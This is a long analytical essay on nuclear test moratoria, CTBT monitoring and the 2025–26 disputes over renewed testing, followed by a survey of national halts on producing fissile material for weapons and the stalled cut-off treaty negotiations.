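India exploded nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan followed on 28 and 30 May. Both then declared moratoria. Like China in 1996, they stopped once they had finished a series of tests. They also needed to limit the damage to their foreign relations, since the United States had imposed sanctions on both. In February 1999 they promised each other to maintain their moratoria unless "extraordinary events" endangered their supreme interests. Pakistan proposed a formal bilateral agreement in 2016, but India did not take up the offer.

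In 2008, the countries that control nuclear exports allowed India to buy reactors and uranium after its foreign minister reaffirmed the moratorium. A new test would endanger that trade. But India may have a technical reason to test. K. Santhanam, a scientist who helped run the 1998 tests, said in 2009 that India's thermonuclear device had yielded much less than announced.

North Korea tested six times between October 2006 and September 2017. In April 2018, before a summit with Trump, Kim Jong Un announced that testing would stop. The next month, his soldiers blew up tunnels at the test site while foreign journalists watched, but he let in no experts to judge whether the tunnels could be repaired. In January 2020 he said he was no longer bound by the pledge. North Korea has not tested again, although the International Atomic Energy Agency reported in 2022 that workers were reopening a tunnel.

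By 14 January 2026 the world had gone eight years, four months and 11 days without a nuclear test, the longest interval since 1945, according to *Good news* (Lendon 2026). The previous record ran from Pakistan's last test to North Korea's first.

### A rejected treaty and a continuing halt

The US Senate rejected the CTBT on 13 October 1999, with 48 senators voting for it and 51 against. Approval required 67 votes. Opponents argued that small tests could escape detection and that the laboratories had not yet proved they could maintain warheads without testing. Clinton said the United States would still refrain from testing. George W. Bush opposed the treaty but did not test either. Barack Obama promised to seek another vote, but none took place, and Trump's first administration said it would not seek ratification.

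Robert Floyd, the head of the test-ban organisation, argues that the treaty already has some legal force. He told Kommersant that a state commits itself to a treaty's aims by signing it, so 188 of 196 potential members have undertaken not to test. The five recognised nuclear powers took a similar position in 2016, declaring that a nuclear explosion would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. But under the law of treaties, a signatory's duty ends once it makes clear that it does not intend to join. The United States has arguably done that by renouncing ratification. American presidents who disagreed about the treaty still kept the moratorium, so their reasons must lie largely outside the treaty.

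### Why the nuclear powers held back

American laboratories can now check ageing warheads without exploding them. Since 1997 they have conducted more than 30 subcritical experiments beneath the Nevada desert. Scientists measure how the plutonium moves and use the results, together with records of old tests, to correct their computer models of a warhead. JASON, a panel of independent scientists, concluded in 2006 that the plutonium cores of most American warheads would last at least a century, which eased one of the main worries about giving up tests.

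This explains how the United States could keep its existing warheads without testing, but it applies less well to states with fewer past tests to check their models against. Lendon gives the totals as 1,030 tests for the United States, 715 for the Soviet Union, 210 for France, and 45 each for Britain and China. Britain can also draw on American help. If everyone resumed testing, China would probably learn more from each explosion than the United States would.

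The American head start therefore gives the United States a reason to prefer that nobody tests, and China a reason to want tests. China has been quickly enlarging its arsenal with warheads whose designs it last tested in 1996. India's doubts about its thermonuclear device give it a reason to test as well. Both countries have refrained even though they might gain technically from testing, so the likely response of other states must matter to them.

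India's experience suggests that the penalties for testing can fade. The United States lifted most of its sanctions on India in 2001, three years after India's tests, and the export exemption of 2008 left India better placed in nuclear trade than before the tests. North Korea has faced far heavier penalties, but the sanctions against it are also a response to its missile programme and its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Neither case shows how severely a great power would be penalised if it were the first to resume testing.

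A decision not to test in 2020 offers slightly better evidence. Officials in Trump's first administration discussed a quick test as a way to press Russia and China into arms talks, the *Washington Post* reported that May. The administration did not order one, and the House of Representatives voted that summer to deny money for it. A test would have faced opposition at home. It would also have freed Russia to test, which is the sanction Schelling described in 1960. A state that tests second can also blame the state that tested first. Since 2023, Russia has said it will test only if another country does, so it could blame Washington if the United States tested first.

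None of these penalties applies to a test that nobody notices, so the durability of the moratoria also depends on detection.

### What the monitoring network detects

The CTBT's monitoring network uses four kinds of sensor. Seismometers record tremors, underwater microphones pick up sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations register very low-pitched waves in the air. Other stations filter the air for radioactive particles, and some also check for xenon, a gas produced by fission that can seep out of an underground cavity. Xenon can show that an explosion was nuclear when seismic data alone cannot. After North Korea's first test in 2006, which had a yield below a kiloton, seismic stations located the explosion at once and a station in northern Canada detected xenon about two weeks later. After the larger test of 2009, no station in the network found a radioactive trace.

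The designers wanted the network to detect explosions equivalent to 1,000 tonnes of TNT anywhere in the world. Floyd says it can now detect 500 tonnes, a thirtieth of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. He expects further improvement, partly because artificial intelligence already helps analysts find faint signals in background noise. But he accepts that the network will never detect yields close to zero, because it was not designed to.

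Decoupling, which means testing in a large underground cavity, raises the detection threshold considerably. In 1966 the United States set off a 380-ton device in a salt cavity in Mississippi, and the cavity weakened the seismic signal by a factor of about 70 compared with an explosion packed tightly in salt. With the same reduction, a 500-tonne explosion would look like one of about seven tonnes. In theory, if ten kilotons requires a cavity of a million cubic metres, 500 tonnes requires one of roughly 50,000, a sphere about 46 metres across. Miners could excavate that, but the tester would have to dispose of the rock without being detected by satellite and keep radioactive gas from escaping.

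In the Nevada experiment of September 2026, American scientists set off a large conventional explosive charge in a very large cavity about 300 metres underground, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*. Matthew Napoli, a deputy head of the NNSA, expects the recordings to help his specialists detect and classify muffled explosions.

Satellite images do not establish what happens at the test sites either. The United States, Russia and China have all built tunnels or buildings at their sites in recent years. Both subcritical experiments, which the treaty permits, and small nuclear tests need tunnels, cables and sealed chambers.

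The treaty provides for on-site inspections to resolve such doubts. In the autumn of 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, rehearsed one in Namibia. Organisers planted evidence, one team played the inspectors and another played the suspected state. Real inspections cannot take place until the treaty takes effect, so the states that have not ratified it are keeping the best means of investigating one another out of use.

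### How little fission counts as a test

Even an inspector at the site would need to know exactly what the treaty forbids. A subcritical experiment has some nuclear yield, since some plutonium atoms split. Whether the treaty allows an experiment depends on whether the chain reaction dies out or grows.

Suppose a hypothetical experiment begins with one fission. If each fission causes 0.9 further fissions on average, the chain dies out after about ten in all, because 1/(1 - 0.9) = 10. If each causes 1.5, the fiftieth generation alone contains 1.5⁵⁰, or more than 600 million. The zero-yield standard allows the first chain but not the second, even though 600 million fissions release only as much energy as a few millionths of a gram of TNT. The chemical explosive around the plutonium releases far more energy, and a distant seismometer would record only the chemical explosion.

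Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, said in his 2026 speech *The CTBT at 30* that all five recognised nuclear powers accept the zero-yield standard. American officials have doubted for years whether Russia observes it. In May 2019 Robert Ashley, head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said that Russia was "probably" not keeping its moratorium in a way consistent with zero yield. The State Department later accused Russia of experiments that produced a nuclear yield, but did not publish their dates or sizes. Russia denies breaking the treaty.

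The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion, so the dispute could be about what happened, what the treaty bans, or both. In October 2026 Russia's deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov accused Washington of introducing approaches to the test ban that did not match the treaty's provisions, but he did not specify which ones. If Russian scientists allowed a tiny growing chain reaction in a steel chamber, Moscow could say it had complied because the treaty sets no threshold, while Washington could call the same experiment an illegal test. Because the work is secret, outsiders cannot find out whether any such experiment took place.

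The governments could reduce this uncertainty without waiting for ratification. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the NNSA, said the United States was open to letting other nuclear powers use radiation detectors to monitor its subcritical experiments if they allowed the same in return. The number of neutrons leaving the chamber would help observers judge whether a chain reaction had grown. Kimball traces similar proposals to 2005, when some governments dismissed them as premature. Neither Russia nor China accepted Hruby's offer. Observers might learn something about warheads even from a legal experiment, so the refusal does not prove that either country cheats.

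### From Russia's revocation to the accusations against China

Russia withdrew its ratification of the test-ban treaty in November 2023 to give itself the same status as the United States, Kommersant reports. A month later it completed the last of the 32 monitoring facilities on its territory, and it still sends their data to the treaty's organisation in Vienna. A government about to test in secret would have had little reason to finish a network designed to detect such tests. The withdrawal was a protest about unequal status, though it also made a future test legally less awkward.

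Trump's announcement was harder to interpret. On 30 October 2025, during a visit to South Korea, he wrote that he had told the Department of War to begin testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in the podcast discussion *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Energy Department, not the Department of War, tests warheads. Some people thought Trump meant missile tests, because Russia had just tested two nuclear-powered delivery systems. His vice-president and defence secretary did not clarify what he meant. On 2 November the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests involved no nuclear explosions. In an interview broadcast the same day, Trump accused Russia and China of secret underground tests.

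Vladimir Putin responded on 5 November. Lendon reports that he directed the Russian military to start preparing for tests, but in the Kremlin's published account he asked officials for proposals on whether to begin preparations. Russia's promise stayed conditional, since Putin said, according to the foreign ministry, that Russia did not plan to depart from its CTBT obligations but would respond if the United States or another member tested.

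The United States made its most specific charge in February 2026. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had hidden its activity by decoupling. He also said China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. China rejected the accusation.

Floyd replied in a statement on 17 February that the network had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, on the day of the alleged test. They were far below the level at which it could identify a nuclear test with confidence, and its data alone could not establish their cause. Kimball reports that records from other civilian networks were also inconclusive. A muffled explosion of a few hundred tons would produce a signal about as weak as that of a coupled explosion of a few tons, so a faint tremor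 is consistent with DiNanno's charge, but also with a small earthquake or a chemical explosion. American intelligence agencies may have other evidence, but they have not published enough for outsiders to assess it.

U.S. and Chinese officials discussed the matter quietly during 2026 on the sidelines of multilateral meetings, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The talks had produced no public agreement by December.

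### The warnings of late 2026

On 31 August the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the General Assembly that even considering new tests was dangerous, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (The Korea Times, 2026). *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban* (Gungor, 2026) reports that, a few days earlier, Secretary-General António Guterres had urged nuclear-armed states to keep their moratoria. Floyd warned in his interview that a test by any major power could set off a "domino effect", including tests by states that had never carried one out.

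In November, Russia's envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, repeated to Kommersant that Moscow was observing its moratorium but would have to answer a test by the United States or anyone else. He complained that the Americans, as often happened, had offered no evidence. He also thought it would be too optimistic to rule out a return to testing, according to Comănescu.

Four days after that interview appeared, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Their joint declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but does not mention testing. The Arms Control Association noted that Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China would discuss arms control. By December no government had announced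 a date for an explosive nuclear test, and Washington had still not said clearly whether Trump's instruction included one.

### How soon testing could resume

In its stockpile plan for fiscal year 2018, the NNSA estimated that a simple explosion would take six to ten months after a presidential order, if the government waived some of the usual procedures. A fully instrumented test that could resolve a question about a warhead would take 24 to 36 months, and a test to develop a new capability would take about five years. A simple test would therefore serve mainly as a political signal.

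Russian officials claim to be ready to test but do not say how many months they would need. In September 2024 the commander of the Novaya Zemlya site, Andrei Sinitsyn, said that his staff could start testing as soon as they received the order. In November 2025 the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, told Putin that the site could carry out full tests at short notice, though both he and Sinitsyn had an interest in sounding prepared.

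| State | Test site | Estimated time to a first test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Nevada | 6 to 10 months for a simple test; 24 to 36 for a fully instrumented one |
| Russia | Novaya Zemlya | No published figure; officials claim short notice |
| China | Lop Nur | No published figure; new tunnels and shafts suggest months rather than years |
| France | None; it dismantled its Pacific site after 1996 | Probably years |
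| Britain | None; it used Nevada | Depends on American permission and preparation |

If these estimates are roughly right, the United States could again be in the position it was in during 1961. Congress, contractors and satellites would reveal American preparations months ahead, giving Russia time to get ready. Russia might then test within days of the first American explosion and continue with a longer series while the United States was still preparing its next test.

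### The case for testing and the case against

Trump argues for equality with Russia and China, which may gain knowledge that the United States lacks if they conduct tests and it does not. Robert O'Brien, his former national security adviser, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2024 that the United States should test new weapons in the real world rather than rely on computer models alone. He has a point about new designs, because the further a warhead departs from those already tested, the less old data can confirm the models. But the current programme to replace and renew American warheads uses designs that the laboratories believe they can certify without a test.

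Palmer Luckey's argument concerns electronics rather than warheads. According to Townhall, he told a conference in November that the models used to protect equipment date from a time when transistors were thousands of times larger than those in a modern phone. He imagined China setting off a nuclear weapon in space to disable electronics across the Korean peninsula just before a North Korean invasion. The danger may be real, but an underground test could not reproduce this effect. Such a widespread electromagnetic pulse occurs when radiation strikes the upper atmosphere, and the Limited Test Ban Treaty has prohibited explosions there and in space since 1963. Luckey also recalled equipment trials at almost every test up to the early 1990s, though all American tests after 1963 took place underground. Engineers could answer part of his question for less money by exposing modern equipment to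 radiation and artificial pulses in simulators.

Opponents of testing include Kimball, Floyd, the United Nations leadership and some people inside the American weapons programme. Brandon Williams, whom Trump chose to run the NNSA, told senators in 2025 that he would not advise a return to explosive testing. Kimball, who runs a group that campaigns for arms control, predicts that an American test would lead other countries to test in turn and damage efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Russia has promised to test if the United States does, which strongly supports the first part of his prediction.

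The two sides disagree most about the value of very small tests. If China and Russia are learning a good deal from explosions too weak to detect, American restraint creates a military disadvantage that grows with time. Kimball does not rule out that China tested in 2020, but he argues that an American test would be the wrong response even if it did. He recommends technical talks and voluntary measures at the test sites instead. The United States could match secret low-yield tests "on an equal basis" without a full-scale explosion. A full-scale explosion would free China to conduct the larger tests from which it has most to gain, and would not reveal what happened at Lop Nur in 2020.

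## Moratoria on fissile material for weapons, 1964 to 2026

Eight months after they signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain announced cuts in the production of material for nuclear weapons. On 20 April 1964 President Lyndon Johnson said that the United States would make less enriched uranium over the next four years. Together with cuts he had announced in January, this would lower plutonium production by 20 per cent and enriched uranium production by 40 per cent. On the same day Khrushchev promised to stop building two large plutonium reactors and to substantially reduce the output of uranium for weapons over several years. The British prime minister, Alec Douglas-Home, told Parliament the next day that Britain had stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons and was gradually ending its military production of plutonium.

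Johnson and Khrushchev had coordinated their statements in private letters, but they signed no agreement and arranged no inspections. Johnson was largely cutting surplus production, since he wanted output to match military needs. Khrushchev gave no figure for his cut in uranium, so nobody outside the Soviet Union could tell whether he made it. All three governments went on producing plutonium for weapons into the 1980s.

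### When production stopped and when governments pledged

The production dates below come mainly from the Arms Control Association's *Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty (FMCT) at a Glance*. The American date for uranium is from *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026), published by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts.

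| State | Last highly enriched uranium for weapons | Last plutonium for weapons | Public pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1964 | 1987 | July 1992 |
| Soviet Union, then Russia | 1987 or 1988 | 1994 | 1989 for uranium, 1994 for plutonium |
| Britain | 1962 or 1963 | 1989 | April 1995 |
| France | 1996 | 1992 | February 1996 |
| China | Between 1987 and 1989 (estimate) | Around 1990 (estimate) | None |

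The United States continued to enrich uranium for submarine reactors until 1992. In July of that year, President George H. W. Bush announced that the country would make no more plutonium or highly enriched uranium for weapons. He opposed the testing moratorium that Congress imposed a few months later, but he gave up little by ending production because the weapons plants had already stopped.

Russia committed not to use newly made plutonium in weapons from October 1994, but three Siberian reactors kept producing weapon-grade plutonium because they also supplied heat and electricity to nearby towns. In 1997 Russia agreed with the United States to keep this plutonium out of weapons and to let American monitors inspect it. The last of the three reactors closed in April 2010. The agreement covers about 15 tonnes of plutonium and apparently remained in force at the start of 2025, although Americans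 probably no longer carry out inspections, according to IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026).

Britain announced its pledge in April 1995. It had not made highly enriched uranium for more than 30 years, but it had received more from the United States during that time. France declared an end to production in February 1996, within weeks of its last nuclear test. It then dismantled its uranium plant at Pierrelatte and its plutonium complex at Marcoule and invited observers to watch, according to Podvig's *Taking stock of the fissile material cut-off treaty process* (2024), a study for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute.

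A state can stop production because it has enough material, or because its reactors are old or too expensive. Without a pledge, it can start again without breaking its word. A pledge gives other governments a standard to judge it by, and the state has to explain any later production. But a state that has already stopped gives up nothing immediately by making the pledge. In Fearon's terms, it ties its hands but sinks no new cost, so the pledge is weak evidence that the state would stop if it still wanted material. France came closest to a costly signal because it demolished its plants, and restoring production would take years and a great deal of money.

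### Existing stocks

The pledges apply only to new production for weapons. At the start of 2025, the world had about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium that had not been used in reactors and about 570 tonnes of separated plutonium, which is chemically extracted from used reactor fuel. IPFM estimates that about 1,100 tonnes of the uranium and 140 tonnes of the plutonium were in weapons or available for them.

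The next table uses Podvig's estimates for 2023. The last column divides each plutonium stock by four kilograms, the amount the United States considers enough for a weapon, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. These figures are useful for comparing the stocks, but not for estimating how many warheads each state could field, because designs differ and many warheads also contain enriched uranium.

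| State | Highly enriched uranium available for weapons (tonnes) | Plutonium available for weapons (tonnes) | Number of four-kilogram amounts of plutonium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 672 | 88 | 22,000 |
| United States | 361 | 38.4 | 9,600 |
| France | 25 | 6 | 1,500 |
| Britain | 22 | 3.2 | 800 |
| China | 14 | 2.9 | 725 |
| Israel | 0.3 | 0.9 | 225 |
| India | None | 0.7 | 175 |
| Pakistan | 5 | 0.5 | 125 |
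| North Korea | 0.7 | 0.04 | 10 |

Russia and the United States each have a little over 5,000 warheads, so neither needs new plutonium to enlarge its arsenal. France doesn't need it either. It has said that it will make new weapons as necessary from material it recovered when it reduced its arsenal in the 1990s, which is consistent with its moratorium because the plutonium and uranium already exist.

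Russia and the United States also agreed in 2010 to dispose of 34 tonnes each of weapon-grade plutonium from their stocks. Russia suspended the work in 2016 but repeated its promise not to use the material for military purposes. It formally left the agreement in October 2025. The United States had already cancelled its disposal programme that May and is now offering nearly 20 tonnes of surplus plutonium to companies that want to develop reactor fuel. The moratoria on production have so far outlasted this signed agreement, though they require much less of the two states.

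### Submarine fuel and civilian plutonium

The pledges allow states to make highly enriched uranium for submarine reactors, even though the same material can be used in a bomb. This exception mattered little while no state was producing weapon-grade uranium for submarines. France uses low-enriched uranium in its naval reactors, and Russia probably uses highly enriched uranium below weapon grade. British submarines need weapon-grade fuel, which Britain has been getting from the United States.

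In November 2024 the British government said it was exploring how to make naval fuel again, and promised that this would be consistent with the "voluntary moratorium, established in 1995" (UK Parliament, *Defence Nuclear Enterprise*, 2024). In June 2026 it asked for help from Urenco, a uranium enrichment company with British, Dutch and German owners. The treaty behind Urenco forbids its plants to make weapon-grade uranium for nuclear weapons, but does not mention submarine fuel or stop Britain from building a separate military plant. The Dutch government told its parliament that Urenco was obliged to cooperate. Germany had made no public statement by the time IPFM described the plan.

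Britain has no obvious reason to cheat, since it has about 22 tonnes of highly enriched uranium available for weapons and Podvig estimates that its warheads contain about 2.5 tonnes. But other governments could no longer treat the production of weapon-grade uranium as a sign of a broken pledge. They would need evidence that the new material went into submarines, and navies keep the design of their reactor fuel secret. The same problem will arise later with the United States. Podvig wrote in 2024 that it had no plans to make weapon-grade uranium again, but it has since hired BWXT to build a pilot enrichment plant for military purposes.

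Civilian plutonium is a larger gap by weight. About 430 of the world's 570 tonnes of separated plutonium came from civilian programmes or are covered by a promise not to use them in weapons. Britain has declared about 117 tonnes of civilian plutonium and France about 100. Russia has 66 tonnes, and Podvig says no safeguards or promise prevent it from using them for military purposes. Most of this plutonium is reactor-grade, which is harder to use in a weapon but can still be used in one.

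A state can also obtain material from an ally. The United States and Britain have regularly renewed a 1958 agreement that allows the United States to send Britain nuclear material for both weapons and submarines. A moratorium on production does not cover such transfers.

### How much plutonium a small reactor makes

Plutonium forms when uranium-238, the common form of uranium, absorbs a neutron from the chain reaction and then decays. The amount produced depends mainly on how much heat the reactor has generated. A reactor designed to produce plutonium yields about one gram per megawatt-day, which is one megawatt of heat sustained for a day.

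Suppose a reactor generates 30 megawatts of heat and runs at full power for 270 days in a year:

30 megawatts × 270 days = 8,100 megawatt-days

8,100 megawatt-days × 1 gram = 8.1 kilograms of plutonium

That is enough for two weapons a year, at four kilograms per weapon. A halt matters far more to a state with enough plutonium for 125 weapons than to one with enough for 22,000.

An ordinary nuclear power station generates about 3,000 megawatts of heat and makes more than 200 kilograms of plutonium a year. Operators leave the fuel in the reactor for several years to get the most energy from it. Over that time, some of the plutonium turns into heavier isotopes that complicate weapon design. To make weapon-grade plutonium, operators would remove the fuel much sooner. An outside observer cannot tell from the steam above the cooling towers how long the fuel has been in the reactor.

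### Why production is harder to observe than testing

A nuclear test is a single event, and distant seismometers can record all but the smallest explosions. Producing fissile material takes months and happens inside plants that may have legitimate civilian uses. Satellites can show a new building, and thermal images can show warm water leaving a reactor, but neither shows what the plant is making or for whom. Plants that separate plutonium release radioactive krypton gas, which can reveal that they are operating but not what the state will do with the plutonium.

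Enrichment plants are even harder to judge, because the centrifuges that increase the share of uranium-235 can make either fuel for power stations or material for bombs. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. Making a kilogram of weapon-grade uranium from natural uranium takes about 200 units, so 25 kilograms, which international inspectors treat as enough for a simple bomb, takes about 5,000. A large commercial plant has a capacity of several million units a year. Secretly using one per cent of a plant with three million units would provide enough uranium for six bombs a year without changing how the building looks from above.

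These difficulties make a breach of a production moratorium less likely to be detected than a full-scale nuclear test. They also make it hard for a state to prove that it is complying. France could show that it had demolished its plants, but a state that keeps dual-use plants has to offer more evidence.

### Declarations, old reactors and deferred verification

The United States and Britain are the only nuclear-armed states that have published the size of their military stocks of plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Several states report their civilian plutonium every year to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, but the reports are voluntary and states don't have to prove they are accurate. Podvig points out that when a state stops reporting, others learn that its policy may have changed but cannot demand an explanation.

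Scientists can check a declaration of past plutonium production by examining the reactors that made it, a method called nuclear archaeology. Many of these reactors contain graphite blocks, which slow down the neutrons. The neutrons gradually alter tiny impurities in the graphite, such as boron. By measuring the different forms of boron in small samples, scientists can estimate how many neutrons passed through the graphite and therefore how much plutonium the reactor made in its lifetime. The method requires the reactor's owner to preserve the graphite and let scientists take samples. The estimate also has a margin of error. If a state had made 100 tonnes, an error of two per cent would be two tonnes, enough for 500 weapons.

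Neither method shows inspectors how much material is inside warheads, because no state is likely to let them look. In 2017, Podvig and Joseph Rodgers proposed a way around this for UNIDIR, called deferred verification. A state would declare its total stock and divide its facilities into an open part and a closed part. Inspectors would measure all the material in the open part. They would not enter the closed part, where the state kept its weapons, but would count all the material that went in or came out. As the state dismantled weapons, it would move their material into the open part. Once the closed part was empty, the inspectors could compare the total with the original declaration.

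If anyone found a secret stock elsewhere, it would prove the state was in breach, since all its material was supposed to be in one part or the other. But a false declaration about the closed part might go unnoticed for decades, and nobody could check it if the state never gave up its weapons. Deferred verification is therefore most useful to governments that expect deep disarmament, and less useful to a rival that wants to know how many warheads a state could build next year.

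### China's undeclared halt

China produced its first military stocks at two enrichment plants and two plutonium reactors. In August 1987 the government ordered the reactor and reprocessing plant at Jiuquan to close. According to a Belfer Center presentation, the other reactor, at Guangyuan, closed that year too. The Arms Control Association thinks plutonium production ended in 1990 or 1991. China has never confirmed a date, but outside experts generally agree that production had stopped by the early 1990s.

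China has nevertheless refused to promise that it will not resume producing fissile material for weapons. In 2022 it voted against a United Nations resolution calling for a moratorium and treaty negotiations. The General Assembly adopted the resolution by 171 votes to three, with Iran and Pakistan also voting against, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2023(9) FMCT* (2023). By contrast, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026) states that China has always kept its moratorium on nuclear testing. On fissile material, China supports a treaty and insists that the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva is the only place to negotiate one.

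China's small plutonium stock is a plausible reason why it has not declared a moratorium. Its estimated 2.9 tonnes is enough for about 725 weapons at four kilograms each. Washinmura's *Global Nuclear Weapons Spending Hits Record High in 2025* (2026) cites a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimate that China had around 620 warheads in 2026. On these figures, it could build only about 100 more without new plutonium. The Pentagon expects it to have over 1,000 by 2030, which would require at least four tonnes. China would need less new plutonium if its warheads use less than four kilograms each or if outsiders have underestimated its stock. But if it means to keep expanding its arsenal, a moratorium would probably limit it within a few years, whereas the other four recognised nuclear powers have much more material than they use.

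China could get the plutonium from the two CFR-600 breeder reactors it has built at Xiapu, on the coast of Fujian province, which can make more plutonium than they consume. A breeder's core can have a blanket of uranium around it, and the plutonium that forms there is weapon-grade. The first reactor began trial operation in 2023. The second probably started in the autumn of 2026, according to Zhang (2026), who relies on Chinese sources because the government has announced nothing. Heat images from October are consistent with this, but they don't show which reactor is running because both discharge their cooling water at the same place.

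There are also reasons to take China's civilian explanation seriously. China is building many nuclear power stations, and other countries have developed breeder reactors to make better use of uranium. Russia supplied the fuel for the first reactor and, according to an industry source, for the second. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said in February 2026 that Russia was supporting China's nuclear build-up, according to Fortune (2026), but the published supply agreement forbids military use of the fuel and of any plutonium made with it.

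That restriction may not last. The Russian contract for the first reactor covers seven years of fuel, and China has completed two plants that could make its own fuel for the breeders. Podvig says the ban applies as long as a reactor uses Russian fuel. If it also depends on the use of Russian technology, as Zhang's wording suggests, changing the fuel might not end the obligation. Either way, China made the promise to Russia, and other governments have no right to check whether China keeps it.

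China also finished three more enrichment plants between December 2025 and April 2026, and they could begin operating by the end of 2026. Zhang estimated in September that the new plants at Lanzhou and Hanzhong would bring China's total capacity to about 14.4 million separative work units a year. This would meet the needs of the 110 gigawatts of nuclear power that China plans to have by 2030. The third plant, at Emeishan, would add 1.5 to 2 million units, for a total of about 16 million. The extra capacity may be for later reactors or for export, but one per cent of the total would be enough to make 800 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year, or enough for 32 simple bombs.

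China made its intentions harder to judge in 2017, when it stopped reporting its civilian plutonium. Its last report, for 2016, declared 40.9 kilograms. Shortly before the reports ended, China had started up its first civilian plant for separating plutonium, and it has since been building larger ones. Nothing published shows that China has resumed production for weapons. It could ease some of the suspicion by reporting its civilian plutonium again, which would reveal nothing about its warheads.

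### India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea

None of the four nuclear-armed states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty has declared a moratorium on production. India makes plutonium for weapons and highly enriched uranium for submarines. According to a United Nations record, India said in a 2023 debate there that it did not support calls for a moratorium. It also has about ten tonnes of reactor-grade plutonium outside international safeguards. It uses this plutonium to fuel its first breeder reactor, which can make weapon-grade plutonium.

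Pakistan makes both plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. According to Podvig, its four reactors at Khushab could produce up to 40 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for ten weapons and equal to eight per cent of its estimated stock. Pakistan would therefore give up a lot by halting production, particularly since its officials count India's ten tonnes of reactor-grade plutonium as a potential source of weapons.

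Experts disagree about whether Israel, which does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, still produces fissile material for them. IPFM lists it among the states still producing military fissile material and reports that it probably makes plutonium. According to Podvig, its old reactor at Dimona now seems to make tritium, a gas that increases the yield of warheads but decays quickly, so states have to replace it. Observers can see the reactor but have to infer what it makes, which is the usual difficulty in monitoring production. North Korea can make plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and both programmes appear to be active.

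### Why there is still no treaty

In December 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a treaty to ban the production of fissile material for weapons. The Conference on Disarmament asked a Canadian ambassador, Gerald Shannon, to consult its members, and in March 1995 it accepted his proposed mandate to negotiate a "non-discriminatory, multilateral and internationally and effectively verifiable" treaty. More than thirty years later, substantive negotiations on the fissile material cut-off treaty (FMCT) have not begun.

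Shannon's mandate mentions only production, because members of the Conference could not agree on whether to include existing stocks. He secured their consent by noting that any of them could raise the matter during the talks, so the Conference adopted the mandate with the main dispute unsettled. The states with large stocks wanted to ban only future production. Others objected that such a treaty would preserve the advantage of those that had produced the most. Cuba took that view at the United Nations in 2025, when it abstained on a resolution about the treaty.

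The Conference decides by consensus, so a dispute on another subject can also block its work. From the late 1990s China wanted parallel talks on preventing an arms race in space. A Chinese perspective published by the Belfer Center links this to American plans for missile defence and space weapons. China would want the option of building more warheads if defences might stop some of its missiles, so it was reluctant to limit its supply of plutonium first. The United States also caused delay. In 2006, under George W. Bush, it proposed a 15-year ban with no provisions for verification, which contradicted the 1995 mandate. It accepted verification again in 2009 under Barack Obama.

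That year the Conference agreed on a programme of work that included negotiations, but Pakistan has blocked them ever since, mainly because it has less fissile material than India. The 2008 decision to let India buy uranium abroad strengthened Pakistan's objection, since India could use imported uranium in power stations and keep more of its own for weapons. In 2024 Pakistan's delegate told the United Nations that states with tons of excess material were promoting "cost-free proposals", according to a United Nations summary. That is a fair description of a production ban for the United States or Russia, though Pakistan has its own reasons for saying so.

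Podvig suggests that the two sides could compromise on a treaty that bans only future production but also requires members to declare their stocks, or sets up a system for eliminating any material they choose to give up. India could also accept monitoring to show that it was not using its reactor-grade plutonium in weapons, and still be allowed to burn it in its breeder. Such monitoring might answer Pakistan's complaint about the ten tonnes, but it would not close the gap in military stocks or prevent India from using foreign uranium to free its own for weapons.

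The voluntary halts may have weakened the case for a treaty. Four of the five recognised nuclear powers already save money and gain a good reputation from their moratoria, without inspectors in their plants. A treaty would mainly bring them intrusive verification and, if it worked, limits on China, India and Pakistan, which those three have little reason to accept. Before 1996, in contrast, France and China expected a test ban and hurried to finish their tests, and the United States had a legal deadline for ending its own.

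But the halts cannot be the main cause of the deadlock. The test ban negotiations succeeded even though four of the five nuclear powers had already stopped testing when the talks began. The four powers that renounced production would have had plenty of material even without the pledge, so their interest in a treaty would have been just as weak. Their surplus explains both why they found the pledge easy and why they have not made greater concessions to make it legally binding. Pakistan, which has made no such pledge, would still have objected to a treaty that left India ahead.

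In September 2024 twelve countries launched FMCT Friends, a group Japan had proposed that March, to build support for immediate negotiations. The members are Australia, Brazil, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Nigeria, the Philippines, Britain and the United States. France, Britain and the United States are nuclear powers that had already declared a halt to producing fissile material for weapons. The group includes none of the states that still produce it, and neither China nor Russia.

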